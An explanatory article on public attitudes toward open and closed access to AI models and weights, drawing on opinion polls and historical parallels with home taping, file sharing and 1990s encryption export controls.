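# Public attitudes toward access to AI models and weights as capabilities spread

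## What access to an AI model means, and how attitudes to it are measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other output from patterns it learned in large amounts of data. At first, its developer decides who else can have access to it. Some developers only let the public type questions into a website, while others post the whole model online for anyone to download. Citizens, companies and governments disagree about which approach is wiser.

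They disagree partly about spread, the growth in the number of people and organisations able to use a given capability. Spread may weaken support for control, because a rule that stops nobody looks pointless, or strengthen it, because more people come across the technology and its harms. Support may also stay the same while control becomes less effective.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

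Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model splits a prompt into fragments, turns them into lists of numbers, and multiplies and adds these with its weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for each fragment that could come next. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model.

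A model's weights are stored as a file. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Kimi, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Raffi Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. Anyone may download the model, but few people own hardware that could run it.

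Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models from open-source software because their developers usually keep back the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's app or programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model.

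Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does or how it behaves. A hospital might train a general model on a few thousand of its own records until it drafts notes in the hospital's style. Bengio and colleagues list medical note-taking, legal drafting and support for minority languages as uses of fine-tuning. It is attractive because it starts from a finished model, whereas training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

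Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A firm might send 100,000 mathematics problems to a strong closed model, save the worked solutions, and train a small model to produce similar ones. The small model gains some of the strong model's ability, even though the firm never sees the strong model's weights. In 2025 and 2026, developers and governments argued over whether this is theft.

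### From a chat window to a full download

Developers can offer several kinds of access between a chat window and a full download, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". The usual scheme comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a later version that drops the staged level and splits API access by whether customers may fine-tune the model. The table below condenses it.

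| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model inside one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
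| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code | Also inspect and rerun the training; some licences restrict use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The large step in the table is from API access with fine-tuning to open weights, because the developer can withdraw access only at the levels listed above open weights. Some developers have tried to make this step smaller with a gated download, which only approved applicants receive, but the gate doesn't control the copies that recipients make.

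### Why nobody can recall published weights

A closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. Every request goes through those computers, so the developer can log or refuse it, close the user's account, and fix a problem for every user at once. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

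A developer that publishes a model's weights and later regrets it can delete its own page and ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove other postings. Bengio and colleagues think such removals deter many casual misusers. But the developer cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can post it again. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem, because the old copies still work and nobody has to switch. Critics of open release quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) made the same complaint, that flaws in published weights "cannot be repaired centrally". People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer built into the model. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its developer would face the same problems, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December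 2025.

Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, thinks people overrate what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. He argues that a laboratory can revoke access only under its contracts with customers, and that the attackers it fears were never customers. He is right that revocation only works on customers. But as long as no downloadable model matches the closed ones, everyone who wants their capabilities has to become a customer, so a laboratory can cut off any of them. Revocation fails to the extent that substitutes exist, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year.

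Regulators already have terms for this problem. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Foreign availability is the principle in US export law that a control loses its purpose when buyers can get a comparable product abroad.

### Who can refuse what

An access right is legal or contractual permission to use, download, modify or copy a model. The developer or a state can refuse it, and sometimes a host can too. A host is a company that stores the model's files or runs the model for others.

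Using a model means getting answers from it, and the developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, a country or a single request. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts that in 2026, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work on a break-in to its own systems. The company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A developer has no practical way to refuse someone who runs a local copy. A state can still restrict use by law, but it must find the machine to enforce the restriction.

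The developer first decides whether to make a model available for download. A host can then remove the files, and a government can forbid its companies to publish them or its residents to download them. Proposals in Washington to bar Chinese open models are examples of such government bans.

Limits on modifying a model are harder to enforce. Customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that service. Anyone who holds open weights is technically able to change them, so only a licence or a law can restrict modification. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that some leading firms have presented strict licences as responsible gatekeeping. States also have trouble defining what a ban would cover. The Atlantic Council, which opposes a ban, asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative on a server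 in Europe.

Copying a model can mean sharing its weights, which a licence can forbid and a hosting site can make harder. It can also mean distillation, which is training another model on the first one's outputs and doesn't require the weights. A developer can prohibit distillation in its terms of use and close the accounts responsible, if it can distinguish them from ordinary heavy customers.

A person could reasonably want to let everyone use a chatbot but let no one download the model behind it. A survey question about "access to AI" would not distinguish that person from someone who wants to allow both.

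### Answers, behaviour and regulatory stance

Psychologists commonly divide an attitude into what a person thinks, feels and does. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that 88% of the questions in 189 opinion surveys were about what people know or believe, 7% were about behaviour and 4% were about feelings.

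Measuring attitudes to access takes more than one kind of evidence. Besides polls, it can draw on behaviour, such as whether people download models, pay for them or get around blocks on them. It can also draw on regulatory stance, meaning what a government does or proposes, which can differ sharply from what its citizens tell pollsters. In August 2025, weeks after the White House came out against regulating AI, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, reported that majorities in both parties supported five proposals to regulate it.

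People's use of AI can also differ from their opinion of it, so growing use doesn't prove growing approval. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of Americans must belong to both groups.

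### Reading a poll about access

Pollsters seldom check whether respondents know what weights are, and the indirect evidence suggests that few do. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT and 31% had heard of DeepSeek, one of the best-known makers of open-weight models. The survey also found that 67% recognised "Meta AI / Llama", but that option combines a chat assistant with a family of downloadable models, so it is weak evidence of how many people know about the models. Most Americans rate their own knowledge of AI as basic or working, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). People tend to overrate their knowledge, though. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a political candidate whom Ipsos had invented.

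Many people have no view, and survey questions often leave no way to say so. Only 11% of the questions that Dreksler and colleagues examined offered a "don't know" option. People do choose such an option when pollsters offer it. In a poll commissioned by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), for example, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Uncertainty can also distort comparisons between people who use AI and people who do not. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China leads in AI. Among chatbot users, 28% were not sure, compared with 38% of non-users, and 36% of each group named China. If the unsure are left out, 50% of users and 59% of non-users named China. Both calculations are valid, so a writer could report either no difference or a clear one.

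Wording affects answers even more. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) draws on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of policies. According to the institute's online summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety standards, while 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation. The survey can therefore be quoted accurately to suggest that the public supports a ban or that it opposes one. Questions about weights have the same problem. A pollster could describe the same rule as stopping hostile states from downloading powerful AI or as stopping scientists from downloading free software.

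Background text can also affect answers. Before the institute's questionnaire asked about government testing of new models, respondents read that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and then read supporters' arguments for testing. Dreksler and colleagues warn that later writers often cite such results without mentioning the arguments respondents had read. Arguments do not always determine answers, however. In the Maryland survey, majorities were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured the proposals.

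Many of these polls have sponsors with an interest in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens paid for a March 2026 poll, which found wide support for AI guardrails and copyright protection. A sponsor's interest affects which questions get asked and which answers get published, though it does not make the results false. Respondents' opinions cannot settle whether a survey was fair either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* defends its voter survey by noting that respondents, if anything, suspected it of favouring AI. This is weak evidence of fairness, because many of those who wrote comments were furious about AI, and furious people tend to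 see neutral questions as too favourable to what they oppose.

For a random sample of 1,000 people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 250, such as the heaviest users of AI, it is about 6. Most AI surveys do not use random samples, so the formula understates their error. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults through panels that people join by choice, with a response rate of 7.9%, according to its questionnaire.

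To learn whether views change as AI spreads, researchers have to ask comparable samples the same questions repeatedly. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that did this for American attitudes to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has since asked a randomly recruited panel a core set of questions twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and it reports the answers by how much people use AI. The two waves are only about four months apart, which leaves little time for attitudes to change.

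## Home taping and file sharing, 1976 to 2012

Surveys of attitudes to AI access go back a few years at most, but the record on home copying is much longer. Americans began taping television and music at home before anyone had settled whether they were allowed to. Over the next three decades, courts ruled on home copying, legislators argued about it and pollsters asked about it, while the number of people doing it kept growing.

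### The Betamax case

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that could tape one channel while its owner watched another. The studios argued that owners who taped their programmes infringed copyright, and that Sony was liable for selling the machine. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and a court order against further sales, but nothing from the owners. The only owner they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their law firm.

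The case took more than seven years, and video recorders spread quickly in that time. The table lists the main events beside the share of television-owning households that had a video recorder each February, taken from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). About 98% of American households had a television.

| Date | Event | Households with a video recorder |
|---|---|---|
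| 1976 | The studios sue | No figure (0.3% in 1978) |
| 1979 | A trial court rules for Sony | 0.5% |
| October 1981 | An appeals court rules for the studios | 1.8% |
| January 1983 | The Supreme Court first hears the case | 5.5% |
| January 1984 | The Supreme Court rules for Sony | 10.7% |
| October 1992 | Congress passes a law on home audio taping | 75.0% |

VCR ownership grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 2 every year from 1980 to 1986, including the two years when the most recent judgment held that home taping was illegal. Neither that 1981 ruling nor the 1984 ruling that reversed it visibly changed the pace.

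The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Copyright law had no rule on when a seller of copying equipment is liable for what buyers do with it, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed one from patent law. Under that rule, a company may sell such equipment if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony's Betamax video recorder therefore needed only one significant lawful use, and Stevens found it in time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch once later.

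Many copyright owners did not mind time-shifting. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10% of television programming. Officials from professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to home taping, and so did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. The majority held that viewers could also time-shift the studios' own programmes without permission because this was fair use, an exception in copyright law that depends partly on whether a use harms the market for the work. Viewers were not selling their tapes, and the broadcaster had already invited them to watch for free. The studios admitted they had suffered no harm so far and could not show that future harm was likely.

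Much of the evidence for a right to record television at home, which most households would later use, came from a small group of early enthusiasts. Sony and the studios both surveyed Betamax owners in 1978, when roughly one household in 300 had a video recorder. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed.

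Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that making even one unauthorised copy infringed the statute. He argued that Congress had considered an exemption for private copying and rejected it. He also noted that Sony had at times advertised the Betamax as a way to "build a library", which is not time-shifting. The majority replied that Congress could change the law, but that the representatives of "the millions of people who watch television every day" had not yet outlawed taping.

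Some members of Congress had already tried to protect home taping. *Consumer Rights v. Studio Greed*, a campaign sheet of the period, lists bills to legalise non-commercial taping that members introduced in response to the 1981 ruling, with nine co-sponsors in the Senate and more than 60 in the House. A rival proposal would have put a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Recorder owners can hardly have been the only source of support for legal taping, because only about 3% of households had a recorder in early 1982. Manufacturers and shops had a larger stake, and General Electric, Hitachi, Sanyo, TDK and the retailer Sears all filed briefs on Sony's side in the Supreme Court.

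### What Americans thought of taping in 1988

By the late 1980s the main dispute was over music. Record companies and electronics makers had each paid for surveys, which disagreed on whether home taping reduced the industry's sales or brought it new buyers, so Congress asked its own research agency to investigate.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989) surveyed 1,501 people aged 10 and over in September and October 1988 and found that 41% had taped music from a broadcast or a recording in the previous year. Surveys in 1978 and 1979 had put the figure at 21 or 22%.

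The interviewers described several kinds of copying and asked people to rate each from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 7 (perfectly acceptable). Of those questioned, 75% gave at least 5 to taping a record they owned for their own use, and 63% to taping it for a friend. Most people disapproved only of taping to sell, which 76% scored at 3 or below. Knowledge of the law had little influence on these views, since 76% also said they knew little or nothing about copyright and home taping.

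People who had taped in the past year rated each kind of copying about one point higher than those who had not. That gap alone does not show that taping made people more tolerant, because those who saw nothing wrong with it were presumably more likely to start. Even those who had not taped rated copying one's own records for personal use 5.6 on average.

Adults then judged four possible restrictions, and majorities called all four unfair: recorders that could not copy commercial recordings (56%), recordings that nobody could copy (55%), a fee on recorders (57%) and a fee on blank tapes (59%). Leaving things as they were seemed fair to 63%. The Office of Technology Assessment found no group that favoured any of the restrictions, even among people who did not tape.

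People in other countries had more sympathy for fees. A Canadian survey of about 500 people, funded by music trade groups, found strong support for compensating copyright owners, and the heaviest tapers favoured a levy on blank tapes. West Germany already had such a levy, which raised 93.5 million marks in 1987. A levy lets people keep taping and compensates rights holders, so heavy tapers who fear a ban may consider it a good deal.

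### The settlement of 1992

Digital audio tape made home taping a pressing issue in the United States. Sound quality dropped with each cassette copy of a copy, but digital recorders could make copies of copies with almost no loss. In 1986, Japanese and European manufacturers announced that they would sell these recorders to American consumers, and the record companies feared the result.

A bill before the U.S. Senate in June 1990 would have required every digital audio tape recorder to have a chip that let people copy an original recording but not copy the copy. The bill did not say whether home taping was legal, and it offered songwriters and record companies no royalty. Congress told the industries to negotiate. The Audio Home Recording Act of October 1992 enacted the compromise they reached, which kept the limit on copies of copies and made manufacturers and importers pay a royalty on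 digital recorders and blank digital media. In return, copyright owners gave up the right to sue consumers for taping music at home for non-commercial use.

Four years earlier, majorities had called both fees and copying limits unfair. Congress imposed both, but only on digital machines that few people owned, not on the cassette decks that 94% of the 1988 sample had. Cassette taping was by then too common for anyone to propose taking it away, but legislators could still set terms for a machine that most people had not yet bought.

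### File sharing before and after the lawsuits

The 1992 law dealt with recording machines, and few legislators had personal computers in mind. In 1999 a new program called Napster let people search for songs on other users' hard drives and copy them over the internet. The Pew Internet & American Life Project, part of what is now Pew Research Center, began asking about the practice in 2000.

According to the Pew Research Center's *Downloading Free Music* (2000), 78% of those who downloaded music did not consider it stealing. Among all internet users, 53% did not and 31% did. Pew released the findings days before lawyers for Napster and the record industry were due to argue their case in a federal appeals court.

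Pew kept asking, and its later surveys allow a comparison over almost four years.

| Survey | Internet users who download music | Downloaders who care about copyright | Downloaders who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2000 | 22% | 31% | 61% |
| February 2001 | 29% | No figure | No figure |
| September 2001 | 26% | No figure | No figure |
| October 2002 | 32% | No figure | No figure |
| March–May 2003 | 29% | 27% | 67% |
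| November–December 2003 | 14% | No figure | No figure |
| February–March 2004 | 18% | 37% | 58% |

By the spring of 2003, the number of adults who downloaded music had grown to 35 million, and the share of them who did not care about copyright had risen by six points. The heaviest users cared least, according to the Pew Research Center's *Music Downloading, File-sharing and Copyright* (2003). Four out of five full-time students who downloaded did not care, compared with 63% of downloaders who were not students.

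The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, had sued the companies behind file-sharing software, but in June 2003 it announced that it would sue individuals who shared large numbers of songs. It filed the first cases that September, and by the following March it had sued 1,977 people, about one in 13,000 of the 26 million adults who shared files.

Few people were sued, but the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 30% to 14% between June and the end of the year. Some may have stopped admitting it, but Rainie, Madden and colleagues (2004), in *The state of music downloading and file-sharing online*, also used data from comScore, a research firm that tracked which programs ran on its volunteers' computers. In that data, the number of people running Kazaa, the most popular file-sharing program, fell by more than five million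 between November 2003 and February 2004, while some smaller programs gained users. A third of those who had given up downloading blamed the lawsuits.

Concern for copyright also seemed to recover, from 27% of downloaders in spring 2003 to 37% in early 2004. The rise could have come entirely from indifferent people giving up downloading, or saying that they had. Downloaders who cared about copyright made up about 8% of internet users in 2003 (27% of 29%) and about 7% in 2004 (37% of 18%), while those who did not care fell from about 19% to about 10%. The 37% figure also comes from only 213 downloaders, which gives a margin of error of about seven points.

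### Sweden's law and young people's norms

On 1 April 2009 Sweden introduced a law, based on a European Union directive, that let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify customers suspected of illegal file sharing. Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson, sociologists of law at Lund University, surveyed about a thousand Swedes aged 15 to 25 shortly before the law took effect and a similar group some months afterwards. They measured behaviour and social norms separately, asking how often respondents shared files illegally and how strongly people around them, such as parents and friends, thought they should not.

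*Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* (2012) reported that illegal file sharing became less common after the law. Young Swedes were apparently more careful about getting caught, but the norms against file sharing were as weak as before, and they felt no more pressure from people close to them to stop. Norms may take longer than a few months to change, so the survey cannot rule out a slower effect. The law also may not explain the whole drop in file sharing, since the music service Spotify had opened in Sweden the previous October.

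For anyone reading polls about a restricted technology, this means that a fall in use is poor evidence that people accept the restriction.

### How users become a constituency

A political constituency for legal access forms as a technology spreads. Few people notice a ban on something they have never had, but those who own a machine and use it every week are more likely to complain to their representatives if it is banned. The companies that sell the machine have far more at stake than any one owner, so they pay for the lawyers and lobbyists. Owners also find lawful uses for the machine, and after the Betamax ruling those uses protected the seller in court.

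Rights holders also have reason not to antagonise users, who are often their customers. In the 1988 survey, people who had bought recordings in the past year made 88% of that year's tapings from recordings. This helps explain why the record companies sued Napster first, and sued individual users only after losing in court to other makers of file-sharing software.

Napster had tens of millions of users, and most internet users thought that they were doing nothing wrong. Even so, a federal appeals court largely upheld an order against the company in February 2001, and its service closed that July. Unlike Sony, whose contact with customers ended when they bought a Betamax, Napster ran a central index of the songs on its users' computers, so it knew about the copying and could block both songs and users. The company also invoked the 1992 law on home taping, but the court held that the law did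 not cover downloads to a computer.

File sharing continued after the judgment because users moved to programs with no central index. Napster could switch off its index, much as the developer of a closed AI model can cut off a customer, but nobody could switch off the copies of Kazaa on millions of computers.

Two of the companies that distributed such software, Grokster and the maker of Morpheus, won in a federal trial court in 2003 by relying on the Betamax rule. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. The justices left the Betamax rule in place but held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted songs. Their popularity did not help them and may have hurt them, because so much of what their users copied was under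 copyright.

Legislators did not always yield to users either. The Swedish parliament passed its law even though file sharing was widespread among the young. Voters reacted within weeks, giving 7.1% of the Swedish vote in the June 2009 European Parliament election to the Pirate Party, which campaigned for legal file sharing. The party won less than 1% in the 2010 national election, so the anger did not last long enough to change the law.

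Users had more success in the United States in January 2012. The Stop Online Piracy Act would have allowed courts to order American search engines, payment companies and internet providers to stop dealing with foreign sites accused of piracy. Google opposed it, and Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day in protest. Millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress, whose leaders shelved the bill within days.

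Users tended to win when a company with a large lawful business was on their side, as Sony was in 1984 and Google was in 2012. Napster and Grokster were popular but had little else to support them in court. There are only a few cases, and the law differed among them, so this pattern is a reasonable guess. It suggests that the number of users matters less than what they use the technology for and who makes money from it.

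### What licensed streaming changed

Enforcement reduced file sharing without persuading people that it was wrong. Licensed services did not need to persuade them, because the services offered what people had liked about Napster, immediate access to a huge choice of songs at little or no cost, and also paid the rights holders.

The first services sold downloads. Rainie and colleagues found that in early 2004, 17% of Americans who downloaded music were using paid services such as Apple's iTunes, most of which were new. Spotify let people listen to any song in its catalogue without buying it and offered a free version with advertising. It opened in several European countries in October 2008 and in the United States in July 2011. The RIAA had announced in December 2008 that it would stop bringing mass lawsuits against individuals. In 2012 the record industry's worldwide revenue rose 0.3%, its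 first increase since 1999, with both downloads and subscriptions contributing.

Streaming also gave the companies back a kind of control they had lost. People who downloaded songs from Napster kept copies that no company could take back, whereas Spotify subscribers have access to a song only while they subscribe and the service holds a licence for it. Many people who had ignored copyright for years accepted this arrangement because it was easier than keeping their own copies.

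## Encryption software, 1991 to 2000

During the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption software inside the country. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until January 2000 exporters generally needed a licence for strong encryption software, although people all over the world had been downloading it for free since the early 1990s.

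### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s most serious users of encryption were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had good reason to want other countries' codes to stay weak. The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting it required the department's approval. Officials could refuse simply because an export was against the national interest. They had no deadline for deciding, and exporters could not challenge their decisions in court.

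Congress asked for an independent review of this policy, and a committee of lawyers, computer scientists and former officials wrote the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee found that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to see what companies were building, since a company that applied for a licence had to show them its product. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access because of encryption. A control meant to delay a technology's spread succeeds if it does so for a few years, so the technology's eventual spread doesn't prove that the control failed.

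Americans could buy, use and import any encryption, and some kinds were easy to export. Banks abroad could get strong encryption for money transfers, because officials wanted the world's financial system to be secure. From 1992, under an agreement with the software industry, companies could also export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys.

### Searching 40-bit and 128-bit keys

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. An attacker who has a scrambled message and knows how it was encrypted can try one key after another until the message becomes readable. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with a single $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

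A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. At 830,000 keys a second, the computer would need about 15 days to try them all. An attacker finds the key about halfway through on average, which is close to the eight days the student needed.

A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so the same search takes 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ years instead of 15 days. A billion computers, each a million times as fast as the student's, would need 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The table shows how the rules treated each key length in early 1997, for software that gave officials no way to recover the key.

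| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at 830,000 a second | Export rule in early 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | Mass-market programs allowed after one quick review |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | Allowed for two years if the exporter promised to work on key recovery |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | Licence needed, except for Canada |

A 56-bit key was less secure than it sounds. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cracked one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

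The committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit also affected Americans, whom the export rules did not cover. Netscape, then the leading web browser, had a boxed version with keys of up to 128 bits for the United States and Canada, and a 40-bit version that anyone could download. Most American users chose the 40-bit version because downloading was easier. Other companies shipped one weak version worldwide because selling and supporting two would have cost more.

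### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program. A Senate bill worried him because it called on makers of communications equipment to let the government read users' messages. He gave the program away, a friend posted it on bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies. A version released in 1992 used 128-bit keys.

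In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. According to notes that Decius posted to a mailing list (*NRC crypto breifing*, 1996), someone at a briefing on the committee's report that November asked whether the committee had discussed the State Department's failure to prosecute, since PGP was "military strength, and it's out there!"

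By then the government had tried another approach. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The encryption was strong, but federal agencies would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow, and release it to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. The government approved Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and officials hoped that large government orders would make it common.

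A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans followed within weeks. Time (1994) reported that two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve the police's ability to conduct wiretaps. It added, "When informed about the Clipper Chip, 80% said they opposed it." The article summarised the questions without quoting them, so interviewers could have described Clipper as a government key to everyone's telephone or as a tool against drug gangs. The 80% is therefore good evidence that Americans disliked some description of the chip, but not of how many disliked the chip itself.

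Probably very few of those 1,000 people had used encryption software in 1994. They objected because they had telephones and did not want anyone listening, whereas opposition to limits on home taping came partly from people who owned something that the government wanted to take away. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and officials had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

### Did the controls work?

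Supporters of export controls pointed out in the mid-1990s that encryption was still rare abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and a government study had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Critics replied that the security company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996.

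The committee thought each side was partly right. The controls had slowed the use of encryption, because most people used whatever came with their browser or word processor, and those were American. Free programs such as PGP were less of a threat to the NSA, since users had to find, install and learn them. But encryption was also rare inside the United States, where anybody could use it, so the controls were not necessarily why it was rare abroad. Major powers built their own codes anyway. And software was much harder to control than tanks, because anyone with one smuggled disk could make any number of perfect copies.

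Many encryption products were available, but some were poorly made. The committee read manuals and brochures for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. American software was not reliably better. In less than two hours, an amateur reviewer opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

The committee recommended that the government encourage wide use of encryption and gradually relax export controls without abolishing them. It judged that wide commercial and private use was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm.

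### The 1996 transfer and foreign availability

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The White House (1996) cited the "increasingly widespread use" of encryption to protect privacy, and the value of the market to the American economy. The spread of encryption was thus an official reason for changing the controls, although the change was smaller than it looked.

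Products on the Commerce list normally benefit from the principle of foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the rule in force in June 2026, sets out how an exporter can use it against a national security control:

1. The exporter submits evidence, such as catalogues or technical articles, that a comparable product is available elsewhere.
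2. If the evidence looks sufficient, the bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, opens an assessment. It publishes a notice and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies what they know.
3. The bureau applies four tests. Buyers in the country concerned must really be able to get the product, it must come from a source outside the United States, there must be enough of it to defeat the control, and its quality must be comparable.
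4. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the answer is yes, the department must lift the control or grant the licence, unless it has a separate foreign policy reason to refuse.
5. The president can still keep the control on national security grounds, but must then press the governments of the supplying countries to cut off the supply.

Software easily meets the quantity test, because anyone with one copy can make as many as they need. If the US government had refused to let an American company sell a 128-bit email program to a bank in Singapore in 1999, the company could have pointed to Baltimore Technologies, an Irish-British firm that sold secure email software with 128-bit keys. If Baltimore could export it freely, the American company would have had a strong case.

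Moving encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996 would have given exporters, for the first time, a legal argument based on the availability of comparable products abroad. An executive order that Clinton signed the same day, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), prevented this by exempting encryption from the foreign availability rules. Clinton found that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that nobody could argue the point in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to, the same discretion the State Department had when encryption was on the Munitions List. The exclusion was still in the rule in June 2026.

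The government also still hoped for key escrow, which it now called key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran export licensing, issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to develop or market products whose messages officials could read with legal authority. The bureau checked their progress every six months.

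### Published information and the Bernstein case

American export rules generally do not cover published information. *Published*, an entry in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the current definition. Unclassified software or technical knowledge counts as published if someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, for example through a journal to which anyone may subscribe. Anyone may then send it abroad without a licence.

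This rule was awkward to apply to encryption. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook with complete programs printed in it, but told him he needed a licence for a diskette containing the same programs. The 1996 order defended this distinction by saying that the government controlled encryption software for what it did on a computer, not for any information it conveyed. Electronic copies therefore stayed under control even after publication. Printed books remained exempt, though officials reserved the right to restrict ones that a reader could easily scan. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP used this exemption to take printed books of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program legally.

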